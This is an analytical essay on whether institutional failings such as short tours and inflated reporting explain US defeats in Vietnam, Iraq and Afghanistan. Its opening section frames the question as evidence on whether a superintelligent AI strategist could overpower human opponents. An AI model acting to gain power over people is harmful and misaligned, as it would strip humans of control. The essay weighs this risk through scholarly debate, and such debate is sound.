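# Whether Institutional Failings Explain the Defeats of Information-Rich Militaries

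## What is being claimed, and what would show it?

The United States fought long wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan against enemies who had far less money, technology and data, and it did not get the outcomes it sought. All three were largely wars of counterinsurgency, meaning the effort of a government or an intervening power to defeat an armed movement that lives among the population. Soldiers and historians have argued over the causes for decades. The defeats also bear on a newer question: whether a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, could overpower human opponents. The argument runs like this:

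1. Information-rich militaries, which collected and processed much more data than their opponents (whether or not they understood the war better), lost.
2. Therefore intelligence has limited power in war, and a superintelligent AI might fail as those militaries did.
3. The reply: those militaries lost because of their institutions. Soldiers went home about when they had learned the job, officers had career reasons to send up good news, and nobody commanded the whole effort. An AI would have none of these troubles.

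An institutional failing, in this sense, is a harmful pattern caused by an organisation's rules, incentives or structure, rather than by a lack of data or a lack of ability among its members. The AI described in the reply is a unified strategist, a hypothetical superintelligent system that directs a whole campaign with one set of goals, possibly through many copies of itself.

The premise disputed in the second step is common in writing on AI risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a blog post that collects objections to that case, summarizes it as the claim that AI systems would gain power and resources more easily than humans do because they would be far more intelligent. Adam Elkus (2023), in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, argues that intelligence does not convert into power so easily. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist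 Carl von Clausewitz for the resistance a plan meets from the world, and above all from other people. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you, and that the cleverest people do not run the world. One reader replied under his post that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and pass its memories to the copies.

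Neither writer argues from the three American wars. Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned almost alone, relying on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. That example is awkward for the second step, because subordinates who dare not bring bad news are a clear institutional failing, and someone who holds the institutional reply would claim the case as support. Elkus would presumably say that any planner, however bright, has to rely on others and so will have the same trouble. Much of the dispute is about whether such failings are particular to human organisations or affect anyone who acts through other agents.

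### The three wars

From the 1950s on, the United States tried to keep the south of Vietnam out of communist hands. It funded and advised the French, then the government in Saigon, and sent combat units in 1965 when that government seemed about to collapse. Robert Komer's *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government, puts the peak American force at almost 550,000 troops and the cost by 1972 at more than $150 billion in the money of the time. About 58,000 Americans died. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and Saigon fell in April 1975. By then the southern guerrillas, the Viet Cong, had crumbled, as a 2006 essay in The American Interest points out, and North Vietnam's regular army made the final advance, so it is only roughly right to say that the United States "lost to insurgents" in Vietnam.

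The war in Afghanistan began in 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and ended in August 2021, when the government that the United States had built collapsed and the Taliban took Kabul. American forces peaked at about 100,000 troops in 2010 and 2011. *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the official American watchdog over the rebuilding effort, describes how the aims grew from destroying al-Qaeda, to defeating the Taliban, to taking on the corrupt Afghan officials who undermined the whole project. SIGAR puts American spending at $837 billion on warfighting and another $145 billion on rebuilding. The dead included 2,443 American troops, 1,144 allied troops, at least 66,000 Afghan troops and more than 48,000 Afghan civilians, though SIGAR thinks the civilian figure is probably much too low.

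Iraq is the disputed case. The United States invaded in March 2003 to remove Saddam Hussein and the weapons of mass destruction that it said he had. It found none, and the Bush administration then said the main purpose was democracy. The conventional war lasted a few weeks; an insurgency and a civil war followed. American troop numbers peaked at about 170,000 in 2007, and the troops left in December 2011. By 2014 Congress had appropriated roughly $800 billion for the war.

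Whether the Iraq War counts as a defeat depends on which aim is considered and when the war is judged. In 2006, The American Interest described it as disastrous and inconclusive, with results that had not justified starting it. Violence fell steeply over the following two years. Then in 2014 the Islamic State seized Mosul and much of the north, and American forces returned. The elected government in Baghdad outlasted both the American withdrawal and the Islamic State, though with far more Iranian influence over it than anyone in Washington had wanted. Iraq can reasonably be counted as either a loss or a costly partial success, so an argument that needs three clear defeats has only two.

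### Komer's account of Vietnam

Komer's report is the classic statement of the institutional explanation. He had been a CIA analyst and a White House aide before President Lyndon Johnson sent him to Saigon as one of the top civilians there, in charge of pacification. This meant bringing villages under lasting government control through security, administration and aid. He worked on the war from 1966 to 1968 and wrote the report after he came home.

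Komer asks why the disparity in resources did not produce a different result. He argues that ignorance does not explain it, because many officials understood early on that the war was mainly political. Some writers go further and hold that the presidents knew the odds all along. From the mid-1950s official policy called for a mixed political and military effort, but the effort in the field was overwhelmingly conventional. Komer estimates that in 1966, which was supposed to be a year of renewed emphasis on pacification, the American and South Vietnamese governments together spent less than $600 million on it, or under 3 percent of the war's cost of some $21 billion.

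His explanation is that large organisations do what they already know how to do, whatever the policy is. The American forces had trained and equipped themselves to fight the Soviet army in central Europe, so in Vietnam they sought big battles, bombed the North, and built the South Vietnamese army as a copy of their own. The State Department carried on normal diplomacy with Saigon even while the government there was collapsing. Military intelligence staffs tracked the size and location of the enemy's regular units, as they were used to doing, and neglected the political apparatus that ran the insurgency in the villages.

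That last item matters most for the argument about AI. An enormous effort to collect information was aimed at the wrong thing. Komer attributes this to the habits of the institution. One could also say that a military that keeps counting battalions in a political war is short of intelligence in the ordinary sense of the word, however much data it holds.

Komer says so little changed over the years because of inertia, twelve-month tours that sent people home almost as soon as they had learned their jobs, incentives to conform, and a reluctance to analyse results. He also blames the lack of unified management. Each American agency ran its own share of the war, Saigon ran another, and no single body was in charge of pacification until 1967.

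Komer was not a neutral witness, because the alternative he thought the institutions had neglected was the programme he had run. His case for it rests chiefly on how pacification went after he reorganised it. He acknowledges in his preface that a participant can give too much weight to the constraints he lived with.

Komer is also more careful than the people who borrow from him. After criticizing the American bureaucracy, he writes that the incapacity of the governments in Saigon "may well have been the greatest single constraint" on what the United States could achieve. They wasted much of what they received, and Washington could neither reform them nor do their work for them. Komer thinks this was partly an American failure, since officials seldom used the leverage their aid gave them, but he finds it hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the problem itself and how much from their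 approach to it. He disclaims any theory that bureaucracy was the main cause of the failure. He says that whether an early and serious pacification effort would have worked must remain a historical "if". The American Interest notes that he never claims flawless execution would have saved South Vietnam.

This matters for the third step of the argument because Saigon's weakness lay in South Vietnamese institutions, not American ones. Even a perfectly unified American command would still have had to work through that government, or push it aside and lose the claim to be helping an independent country.

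### Three strengths of the claim

"Institutional failings explain the defeats" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the U.S. military had failings such as short tours, overly optimistic reports and divided command. A stronger claim is that these failings made it perform worse. The strongest is that the United States would have won without them.

Regulations, memoirs and interviews can show that an institutional failing existed. Showing that it did harm requires a comparison with a unit or period in which the failing was weaker and the results were better. Showing that correcting it would have brought victory requires a judgement on the whole war, including how the enemy would have responded and whether the local ally could have held on afterwards.

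SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) distinguishes whether institutional failings existed, whether they did harm, and whether they decided the outcome better than most writing on the subject. Almost everyone SIGAR consulted named personnel problems as among the most critical the effort faced. Tours typically lasted less than a year, and new arrivals repeated their predecessors' mistakes because departing staff took their knowledge with them. This shows that the failings existed and offers fair testimony that they did harm. But SIGAR also says that the speed of the Afghan government's fall raises doubts about whether solving the personnel problems would have changed the outcome, and that even the best staff cannot make up for a weak strategy or for aims that may have been out of reach.

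Other writers go straight from the weakest claim to the strongest. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under President Kennedy whom Komer quotes at length, held that Kennedy's government had developed a promising concept for fighting guerrillas, that the generals never fully carried it out, and that if Vietnam was a failure for that administration, it was a failure of implementation. His evidence is good support for the claim that the concept went unimplemented, but it is little help in judging whether the concept would have worked. Komer himself objects that Hilsman leaves out whether the South Vietnamese could have carried out any American strategy, however good. Going straight to the strongest claim is attractive because, as The American Interest remarks, if bad management was the main problem, better management can bring success the next time.

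A list of institutional failings also proves little about defeat, because militaries that win may have the same failings. Komer says that the constraints he describes exist, to some degree, in all large hierarchies. To illustrate how armed services resist new ideas, he cites the complaints of Vannevar Bush, who headed American military research in the Second World War, which the United States won. Komer argues that these constraints do little damage when an organisation performs the task it was built for, and a great deal when the task is unfamiliar. That is plausible, but it explains defeat by the combination of the institution and the kind of war, rather than by the institution alone.

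The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up, has yet to publish its final report, now due in August 2027. Its *Interim Report 2026* (2026) describes an inquiry focused on "systemic faults" in how leaders made decisions and shared responsibility. The Commission's themes also include Pakistan's role, Afghan dependency and corruption, and the cohesion of the coalition, so its members do not seem to have settled on the institutional explanation in advance.

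How strong a claim the reply in step three needs depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Blocking the inference from "they lost" to "intelligence is weak" requires only that the failings did a lot of harm, since the wars would then be a poor test of what intelligence can do. Concluding that a unified strategist would have won the wars requires the strongest claim, and also requires that such a strategist would escape the failings.

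### Three tests

The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within a single war. Units, districts and months differed in how badly they suffered from a given failing, while the enemy, the ally and the politics in Washington stayed roughly the same. If results were worse where experienced officers had just left, for example, turnover probably did harm. But each war had only one final outcome, so these comparisons can measure the harm without showing whether it caused the defeat.

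Comparisons between militaries can provide evidence about outcomes, because some armies have beaten insurgencies and others have not. But better-run armies tend to differ in other ways too. Komer admired the British campaign in Malaya, which put British and local forces under combined direction. Yet Britain was still the colonial sovereign there, as The American Interest notes, and could give orders that an ally of an independent South Vietnam could not.

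The remaining test is what happened after reform. If an army repaired a failing in the middle of a war and its fortunes then improved, that supports the institutional explanation, unless something else changed at the same time, as it usually did. If the repair succeeded but the army still lost the war, that is evidence against the strongest claim. The American Interest reasons this way about Komer himself: he fixed much of the mismanagement in pacification, but South Vietnam still fell, so the deeper obstacles must have mattered more. This inference is a little hasty, because pacification was a small part of the war and the rest of the war effort was run much as before. SIGAR compares the personnel system to a chain, in which strengthening one link only moves the place where it breaks. A reform that changed nothing may therefore have fixed a harmless failing, or it may have fixed only one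 of several failings that the army needed to fix together.

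## Did short tours erase what the armies had learned?

John Paul Vann, one of the early American advisers in Vietnam, said that the United States did not have twelve years' experience there but one year's experience twelve times over. (Other versions give nine or ten years.) In *Afghanistan* (2018), a speech at the Army War College, John Sopko, then head of SIGAR, said he had heard the same thing about Afghanistan more times than he could count. He called the yearly departure of experienced personnel an "annual lobotomy". If he and Vann were right, these armies had very poor institutional memory, meaning what an organisation still knows after the people who learned it have left. We could then infer little from their defeats about an opponent that never forgets.

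The remark is too neat to serve as evidence. The tours were short, but it is harder to establish how much knowledge the armies lost when soldiers went home, and whether that knowledge would have helped if they had stayed.

### Why the tours were short

In Vietnam the US Army used individual rotation, replacing soldiers one at a time as each finished a fixed twelve-month tour, while their battalions stayed in the country. Officers also served twelve months but usually commanded troops for only six.

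The twelve-month tour predates the large American deployment to Vietnam. *USAF Personnel Rotation in Southeast Asia* (Little and Spink, 2008), a chronology drawn from Air Force records, includes an order from March 1962, when few Americans were in Vietnam. The order cancelled a longer tour and set the length for airmen without their families at twelve months, or fifteen in Saigon. Roger Kaplan, an artillery major who had taught history at West Point, writes in *Army Unit Cohesion in Vietnam* (1987) that a year was also the normal length of a posting without family elsewhere. He adds that planners feared tropical disease, and that a year looked like an improvement because soldiers at the front in Korea had served about nine months on average.

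Two political decisions then made the rule hard to change, and Mark DePue, in a 2006 article on HistoryNet, considers them the most important factors. Congress had limited a conscript's service to two years. By DePue's figures, training took four to six months of that, travel one or two, and leave another two, which left about fourteen to seventeen months for a war. In 1965 President Johnson refused to call up the reserves, although his generals wanted him to, because he feared that a debate in Congress would sink his domestic programme. Without the reserves, the Army did not have enough units to rotate whole units in and out.

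DePue's conclusion that the generals had no other choice seems too strong. The draft law put no limit on career officers and sergeants, and the Air Force, which took no conscripts, had the same twelve-month tour. In 1965 the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, proposed a fifteen-month tour, which he expected to cut the number of replacements needed in Vietnam by 20 percent and make units more effective. The Army staff split over the idea. The chief of staff and the other services opposed it because they expected lower morale, fewer volunteers and more illness, and General William Westmoreland, who commanded in Vietnam, argued that a one-year tour gave a man a goal. The tour stayed at twelve months, but the Army extended the tours of 130 senior officers to nineteen months, so it could make exceptions for people whose continuity it valued.

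From November 1965 the Air Force let aircrew go home early once they had flown 100 missions over North Vietnam or Laos. Planners estimated that those who flew only such missions would finish in about seven months. Little and Spink report that these early departures, along with a shortage of pilots, hampered the squadrons. By the middle of 1968 all aircrew served twelve months, whatever missions they flew.

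Six-month commands had a separate origin, and the draft does not explain them. Westmoreland chose them partly because he expected a short war. He wanted as many young officers as possible to have led men in combat before a war with the Soviet Union, which worried the Army more. The rule also spread the danger among officers and, as senior ones sometimes admitted, helped their careers. Their men, however, served under a series of officers they did not know. HistoryNet quotes a soldier who had five platoon leaders and four company commanders in his one year, and who thought that he and his friends knew more than any of them. Even some who defended the one-year tour objected to six-month commands. Richard Kem, an engineer officer, told an oral historian for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that a year was about as much as many people could take, but that six months in command was certainly too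 short. He recalled that a few months after he arrived, his superiors were thinking of leaving at least some commanders in place for a full year.

By 1968 the Army and Marines were short of experienced men and announced that they would send about 24,000 back for involuntary second tours, according to HISTORY.com's *Military announces it will send U.S. servicemen to Vietnam for second tours* (2009). So many experienced men did return to Vietnam, though not necessarily to the provinces where they had served before.

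### One at a time, or all at once

In Iraq and Afghanistan the Army mostly used unit rotation, replacing a whole unit at once, so the unit's local experience left with it. This policy was partly a reaction to Vietnam. Critics had blamed individual rotation there for filling units with strangers who had no loyalty to one another, and the Army spent decades trying to fix the problem. CSBA (2004), a study from a Washington defence think tank, describes COHORT, a 1980s trial that kept soldiers together. The trial's supporters argued that men who knew one another would cope better with the strain of battle and have time to learn complicated tactics as a team. In 2003 the Army began to move its whole personnel system in that direction. These arguments for keeping units together did not concern soldiers' knowledge of the place they were sent to.

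Tours were also short partly out of habit. John Amble, a veteran of both wars, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that commanders first sent units for short periods because they thought the job would be short, then kept replacing them as the job grew. Aswell (2013), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, likewise traces the system to policy and perceptions of history, and finds no basis for it in strategy or tactics.

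A hypothetical company of 120 soldiers on twelve-month tours illustrates the difference. Under individual rotation, ten soldiers leave and ten arrive each month. On any given day the company includes everyone from new arrivals to soldiers about to go home, and their average time in the country is six months. Under unit rotation, the average over the year is also six months, but it rises from zero on the day the company arrives to twelve months on the day it leaves, and the next company starts from zero.

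On its first day, a new unit knows only what its predecessors have passed on. Suppose each handover preserves 80 percent of what the outgoing unit knew about the district. About a third of the first unit's knowledge would survive five handovers, 11 percent would survive ten, and about 1 percent would survive twenty. A twenty-year war of one-year tours has roughly twenty handovers.

Every unit also learns something for itself, so the 1 percent is less alarming than it looks. If each unit learns a fixed amount, *L*, during its tour and hands on 80 percent of everything it has, the total levels off at *L* / (1 − 0.8), or five tours' worth of learning. If units hand on half, it levels off at two tours' worth. Vann's remark describes the extreme case in which they hand on nothing. An army that kept 80 percent would fight its twentieth year with about five years' experience, which is poor for such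 a long war but much better than one. Some of what the first unit knew would be useless by then anyway, since officials move, allies change sides and people die.

The answer depends on how much of their knowledge departing soldiers pass on, and nobody seems to have measured that. Individual rotation probably preserves more than rotating whole units, because a newcomer lives for months beside people who already know the ground. DePue describes James McDonough, a lieutenant with no combat experience who took over a platoon near a remote Vietnamese village in 1970. The man he replaced had spent six months avoiding combat and had little to teach him, so McDonough relied on the platoon's seasoned sergeants until he had learned the job. If the whole platoon had arrived with him, he would have had no such sergeants. Real turnover was less even than ten men a month, however. Kaplan mentions a battalion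 whose companies went into combat only days after each had taken in 35 new men.

Under unit rotation, nearly all the teaching has to happen during the short period when the outgoing and incoming units overlap. In the opinion piece *Afghanistan Counterinsurgency*, James Emery complains that this period was too brief and that departing units typically took their files with them. Amble writes that units in both wars worked out their own solutions to local problems, but much of that knowledge disappeared between one unit and the next, and the Army did not keep digital records that later units could easily search. Even a unit that returned for a second deployment started afresh. He adds that the lack of a longer view distorted units' judgement. If two bombs hidden in fruit carts go off during a unit's tour, the unit becomes fixated on fruit carts, although insurgents hardly ever used them over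 the whole war.

Some officers wanted to combine individual and unit rotation. In Government Executive's *Staying in the Fight* (2007), an officer named Cardon objected that individual rotation on one-year tours would give units in Iraq 100 percent turnover every year. Unit rotation also replaces everyone each year, but all on one date. Cardon proposed keeping regular Army units in the same areas and rotating small teams through them, four months out and four months home, as the Special Forces do. Teams that keep returning to the same area have less to hand over because they already know it.

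### Did inexperience cost lives?

The most specific figure on the harm comes from studies of the Vietnam War made in 1965 and 1966. They found that in sizeable firefights, battalions under experienced commanders suffered battle deaths at two-thirds the rate of battalions whose commanders had been in post for less than six months. Kaplan takes the figure from *War Without Fronts* (1985), by Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon.

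Learning on the job is the obvious explanation for this large difference, but there are others. Commands normally lasted six months, and superiors may have kept on those who stayed longer because they were good. Commanders who lost many men may have been dismissed before they could become experienced. A battalion whose commander had been there for eight months had itself been in Vietnam at least that long, so some of its sergeants and soldiers would have been experienced too. New commanders, with only half a year to build a reputation, may have picked harder fights. The enemy, who often chose when to fight, may have preferred to attack battalions that were new to an area. If the studies compared raw rates, their results cannot separate these explanations.

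The six-month rule still looks bad under several of these explanations. If new commanders took greater risks because their time was short, the rule caused that too, by making them hasty rather than by keeping them ignorant. The figure is also limited as evidence for the argument about memory, because it measures skill at keeping men alive in a firefight, and a commander can become very good at that without learning who runs the villages around him.

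*The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (2008), a doctoral dissertation at RAND's graduate school, tested the value of stable leadership more directly. It compared Army battalions' proficiency scores from staged battles at the National Training Center in the Californian desert. The Army had changed its personnel system on the assumption that stability makes units effective. If that were true, battalions whose command groups had stayed together should have scored higher, but the analysis found no "prevalent or strong" relationship. A weak one may still exist, and the exercise could not measure the benefit of knowing a particular population. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that keeping leaders together is valuable in itself. It is compatible with Thayer's figure if the benefit in Vietnam came from time spent fighting that enemy, which a stable command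 group at a base in Texas does not get.

### Kaplan's defence

Kaplan's article is a defence of individual rotation, and it is better than the policy's reputation would suggest. He had three main arguments.

One argument for the one-year tour in Vietnam was that it protected soldiers' minds. In the Second World War, American soldiers served until they were killed, wounded or mentally broken, or until the war ended. Army researchers put the limit for front-line troops at about 180 days of combat, after which the survivors broke down at a higher rate than untested replacements. The Army recorded 927,307 cases of battle fatigue in that war and discharged 320,000 of the men, more than the 292,131 it lost in combat. Psychiatric casualties were much lower in Vietnam, and Kaplan credits the one-year limit. Long service in the Second World War also failed to preserve experience in the infantry. In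 Europe, a typical infantry unit suffered casualties equal to its full strength every 85 to 100 days of combat, so few of the original men remained after half a year.

Kaplan also pointed out that the critics had no data. *Crisis in Command* (1978) by Richard Gabriel and Paul Savage, the best-known attack on the policy, had tables for almost every claim except the one that individual rotation weakened units. Kaplan concluded from veterans' memoirs that men in the field formed close groups quickly because they depended on one another for survival, and that most of the drug use and indiscipline happened at the large bases in the rear. Cohesion collapsed only towards the end, once combat had declined and withdrawal had become the aim. The tour had been twelve months throughout the war, so its length is a poor explanation for this late collapse. Memoirs are weak evidence for a claim about a whole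 army, as Kaplan more or less concedes when he says that no authoritative research exists, but his critics had no stronger evidence.

Last, he argued that no alternative was feasible. Rotating whole units would have required the mobilisation that Johnson had ruled out, and much longer tours would have brought back the breakdowns of the Second World War.

All this concerns cohesion and endurance. Kaplan was answering critics who said rotation had made the Army fight badly, and he hardly discusses whether it reduced what the Army knew. His evidence on exhaustion comes from infantrymen. Local knowledge mattered most among advisers, intelligence staff and commanders in counterinsurgency, and few of them spent 180 days of a year in combat. An army could have kept the one-year limit for riflemen and set longer tours for the others, as the US Army in a sense did with those 130 senior officers. Kaplan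 condemned the six-month command as more damaging than the other personnel rules he criticised. Soldiers who had to serve twelve months resented officers who stayed for six, and he thought the turnover raised casualties, which raised turnover further.

### Twenty years of handovers in Afghanistan

There is much more testimony about lost knowledge for Afghanistan, most of it from SIGAR's 2024 staffing report. Eight National Guard units took charge of training the Afghan army between 2003 and 2009, with few standard procedures to keep the work consistent. New advisers needed several months to win their Afghan counterparts' trust, which left perhaps six to nine months of useful work in a tour. Advisers also contradicted their predecessors. Afghan officers grew so used to starting again with new advisers that the coalition had a name for it, "mentor fatigue".

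In the most expensive example, newly arrived staff at the command that equipped the Afghan forces requested $195.2 million in 2013 for specialised military cargo trucks. They did not know that their predecessors had made an identical request, which the White House had already approved. Under pressure to commit the money quickly, they bought the trucks a second time, although the Afghan government did not need them. In 2016 another new team submitted a request for ammunition that the previous team had judged unnecessary.

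Rotation clearly played a part in these mistakes, but longer tours were not the only remedy. The truck order was on record in both Washington and Kabul. Officials could have checked it, but the pressure to spend gave them a reason not to. SIGAR recommends that everyone who leaves a post write a memo for a searchable database, and that every replacement read it. Sopko's speech gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. His staff in Kabul found a study of American aid to Afghanistan from 1950 to 1979, which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had commissioned in 1988. Many of its findings still applied, but his staff could find nobody at USAID who knew it existed.

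Some of the loss was also deliberate. Departing units sometimes explained their procedures, but many incoming units wanted to do things their own way and changed what they found before they understood it. In the worked example's terms, the share of knowledge that survives a handover depends on the newcomers' willingness to learn as well as the old unit's willingness to teach.

A senior American official described to SIGAR how short tours affected the assessment of the war. A new unit would say that its area was going to be difficult, report progress halfway through the tour, and say by the end that it had turned a corner and met its goals. Its replacement would then call the same area difficult and repeat the cycle. Someone who read only one tour's reports would have seen steady improvement and missed that successive units had claimed the same progress for twenty years. Officers had career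 reasons to write like this, but a unit could also have done it honestly, because people who have spent a year getting better at a job can easily mistake their own improvement for improvement in the place.

Researchers should be able to test the harm statistically. The Army scheduled its handovers long in advance, so their dates should have had little to do with how violent a district was that month. A study could compare attacks and casualties in the weeks before and after each handover with those in neighbouring districts where no unit was changing. No published study of this kind is easy to find, though one may exist. The evidence that is easier to find is anecdotal. In a committee transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament recalls witnesses saying that the Taliban timed some attacks to coincide with the troop rotation of autumn 2006, to discourage the arriving soldiers.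 The member then notes that the latest rotation had gone more smoothly, and asks whether this was progress or only the season. A statistical study would also have to separate the effect of handovers from that of the season, because fighting in Afghanistan followed the weather and handovers tended to fall at the same time each year.

### Would longer tours have helped?

Britain replaced its entire brigade in Helmand, the southern Afghan province it took on in 2006, every six months. That made about sixteen handovers in eight years, twice as many as one-year tours would have required, and a common complaint was that each brigadier arrived with his own plan. The Soviet army in the 1980s kept its regiments in Afghanistan and replaced their members over time. Officers typically served two years, and conscripts could spend most of their two years of service there. The Soviets did not defeat the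 insurgents either, so two-year tours were not enough to win. The government they left behind survived for three years after they withdrew, whereas Kabul fell in 2021 before the last American troops had left, but Soviet money and weapons account for much of that difference. With so few cases, and so many other differences between them, the comparison is weak evidence of how much tour length mattered.

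People who have commanded in such wars nevertheless tend to want more time. *Depth vs. Breadth* (Krebs, 2016), a thesis by a US Army major, studied the Special Forces, whose work with foreign troops depends on personal relationships. Their majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels changed jobs every twelve to twenty-four months, as in the rest of the Army, and on any given day most were in their first year in the post. Krebs interviewed more than 25 commanders and experts, and none thought twelve months was effective. General Stanley McChrystal, who had led the coalition in Afghanistan, said that two years was not enough and that a commander probably needed three. In Nordic special forces units, leaders spend three to four years in key jobs. Krebs had no field results to test these expert opinions against, but the agreement is striking because the people interviewed had built their careers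 under the shorter system.

The Pentagon made one serious attempt to keep expertise. In 2009 it set up the AFPAK (Afghanistan and Pakistan) Hands programme to create a group of regional specialists. Members served a year in Afghanistan, a year in a related job in the United States, and then another year in Afghanistan. Before the first tour they had sixteen weeks of language lessons and two weeks on the region's culture. SIGAR reported that the Hands often ended up advising government ministries on subjects they had no background in, and that nobody had trained them to advise. One compared the assignment process to throwing darts at a board. The armed services disliked losing good officers to the programme, and joining it rarely helped anyone's career. Members' longer commitment to the country did little good when the Army had no clear idea what to do with them.

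SIGAR is as critical of short tours as anyone, but says it is an open question whether longer ones were the solution. Marc Grossman, a former American envoy for Afghanistan and Pakistan, told its researchers that most people were confined to the embassy compound and met few Afghans, and that staying longer under those conditions would have changed nothing. Tours were also short partly because American officials kept expecting to leave within a year or two, which gave them little reason to post people for three.

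The case that fits the memory explanation least well is that of a handful of civilians at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, who advised the command on how the war was going. They had been there for seven or eight years, some for a decade or more, and had the institutional memory that everyone said was missing. Jonathan Schroden, a security analyst who met them, told SIGAR that nobody listened to them. When he suggested something, they would say that it sounded good and then explain the complications. New arrivals, who had only months to achieve something, heard this as pessimism. Commanders who had given themselves two years did not want anyone to tell them to stop. Schroden had the impression that the longer people stayed in Afghanistan, the harder they thought it would be to do anything there.

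If everyone had stayed as long as these civilians, perhaps everyone would have seen the difficulties and welcomed the advice, but it is less clear that an army of such people would have won. Rory Stewart, a former British diplomat and politician who also spoke to SIGAR, thought that diplomats who stayed longer and got out of the embassy would have understood the country better. He said this might have led to a better and more limited strategy, but did not claim it would have changed the outcome.

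## Did officers' careers make the reports too optimistic?

An army that kept its people in place for years could still misjudge a war if those people had reasons to report good news. Critics of the American wars describe careerist optimism, in which officers report hopefully because good news helps their promotion and bad news harms it. If this was widespread, a headquarters with thousands of analysts could have been wrong about the war because of what officers chose to put in their reports. An AI that wasn't seeking promotion might then have made much better use of the same information.

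Many reports from these wars were certainly too optimistic, but it is less clear that officers' careers were the reason. An officer may shade a report to win promotion. He may also make something up because his superiors have asked for more than he can find out, or he may believe what he writes. Someone reading the report in Washington can't tell which of these happened.

### From the platoon to the capital

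In Vietnam the Army used the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported, as a measure of progress. A count usually started with a young officer after a firefight. He could search the jungle for bodies, which was dangerous, or he could estimate, and a generous estimate pleased his company commander. The company commander had about six months in the job to make a reputation. Battalion commanders hoped to command brigades, and brigade commanders hoped to become generals. In Saigon, Westmoreland's plan relied on attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so a high count was also evidence that the plan was working. The administration in Washington needed signs of progress to keep the support of Congress and the voters.

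Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who served in Vietnam and later became a professor, once overheard a senior general put pressure on a colonel. His obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), says that when the colonel reported that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, the general replied that brigade commanders were not, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

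Small exaggerations add up quickly in a long chain of command. If the platoon, company, battalion, brigade, division and Saigon headquarters each add 10 percent to the figure they receive, a true count of 100 becomes 177 (100 × 1.1⁶) by the time it leaves Saigon.

A reader could recover the true count by dividing by 1.77, but only if he knew the rate. If each level adds anything from nothing to 20 percent, a reported 177 could mean anywhere from 59 to 177 dead. Discounting is also unfair to honest units. If headquarters assumes the usual inflation, it will read a truthful report of 100 as about 56, and the honest commander will look worse than his neighbours. He then has to exaggerate to get credit for what his men have done.

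### How much can a biased adviser convey?

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can convey when his listener knows he is biased. In the simplest version of their model, the adviser knows the true condition of a district, a number *s* between 0 (lost) and 1 (secure), with every value equally likely. He sends the commander a message, and the commander then chooses an estimate of *s*, called *a*. The commander wants the estimate to be right, so his loss is (*a* − *s*)². The adviser wants the estimate to be too high by an amount *b*, so his loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)². The message itself does not affect either man's loss, and the commander cannot check it.

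Exact figures do not work in this situation. If the commander took them at face value, the adviser would add *b*. The commander would expect this and subtract *b*, so the adviser would add more, and so on. The adviser can still send a rough message, such as "bad", "fair" or "good", that covers a whole band of conditions. He has no reason to lie about the band as long as, for a district exactly on the border between two bands, he is equally happy with the estimates that the two messages produce. This condition makes each band wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* bands and the lowest has width *w*, the widths must satisfy

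*Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

Since *w* has to be greater than zero, the number of distinguishable messages must satisfy

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. It must be below 1, so the adviser can use at most three messages. "Bad" then covers conditions from 0 to 0.13, "fair" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "good" from 0.47 to 1. With a bias of 0.25, the left side is exactly 1 for two messages, so the adviser can use only one, and the commander learns nothing from it.

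When the commander in this model hears "good", he estimates 0.73, the middle of the band, and on average he is right. He can place a failing district quite precisely, but he cannot tell a district that is barely holding from one that is safe. This limit depends only on the size of the adviser's bias, so even a superintelligent commander would face it if he had no other source of information and no way to change the adviser's incentives.

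Real headquarters could check an officer's report by comparing it with those of other advisers, studying captured documents or sending someone to look, and they could punish an officer whose reports proved false. But unlike the commander in Crawford and Sobel's model, they did not know each officer's bias, and some of their members believed figures they should have discounted.

### Kinnard's generals

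The best-known evidence about body counts comes from Kinnard's 1974 survey of Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He sent 60 questions to 173 generals, according to War Room, an online journal of the Army War College. The bookseller World of Books, in its description of his book *The War Managers*, gives a response rate of 67 percent, or about 116 generals, and says that he interviewed twenty.

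Kinnard later told The Washington Post that 61 percent had called the body count "grossly exaggerated". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, which quotes from the book, gives the milder phrase "often inflated" and puts the share at nearly two-thirds. One general gave the career explanation directly, writing that many commanders sent false reports to avoid losing their commands. Another said he had never believed the reports of one division commander.

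The generals surveyed had commanded the units that did the counting, so they had little reason to invent the problem. But they answered after American troops had left, when the body count already had a bad reputation, and the published comments are mostly about other people's lies. A third of the generals did not reply. The survey is good evidence that senior officers thought exaggeration was common, but it cannot show how large it was or how much of it came from ambition.

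It also suggests that many of the people receiving the figures distrusted them. A majority of these generals apparently were not deceived, though the country's leaders may have been.

The Army's own researchers had already told it much the same. Westmoreland, by then its chief of staff, commissioned a study of military professionalism from the Army War College in 1970, after the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai had become public. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a later War College study of dishonesty in the Army, quotes the earlier study's finding that inaccurate reporting was "rampant". Officers of every rank in the sample, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, perceived it. A captain told the researchers that officers had to lie, cheat and steal to meet their superiors' impossible demands and the requirements for statistics. He blamed excessive demands, which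 is not quite the same as saying that officers lied to get ahead.

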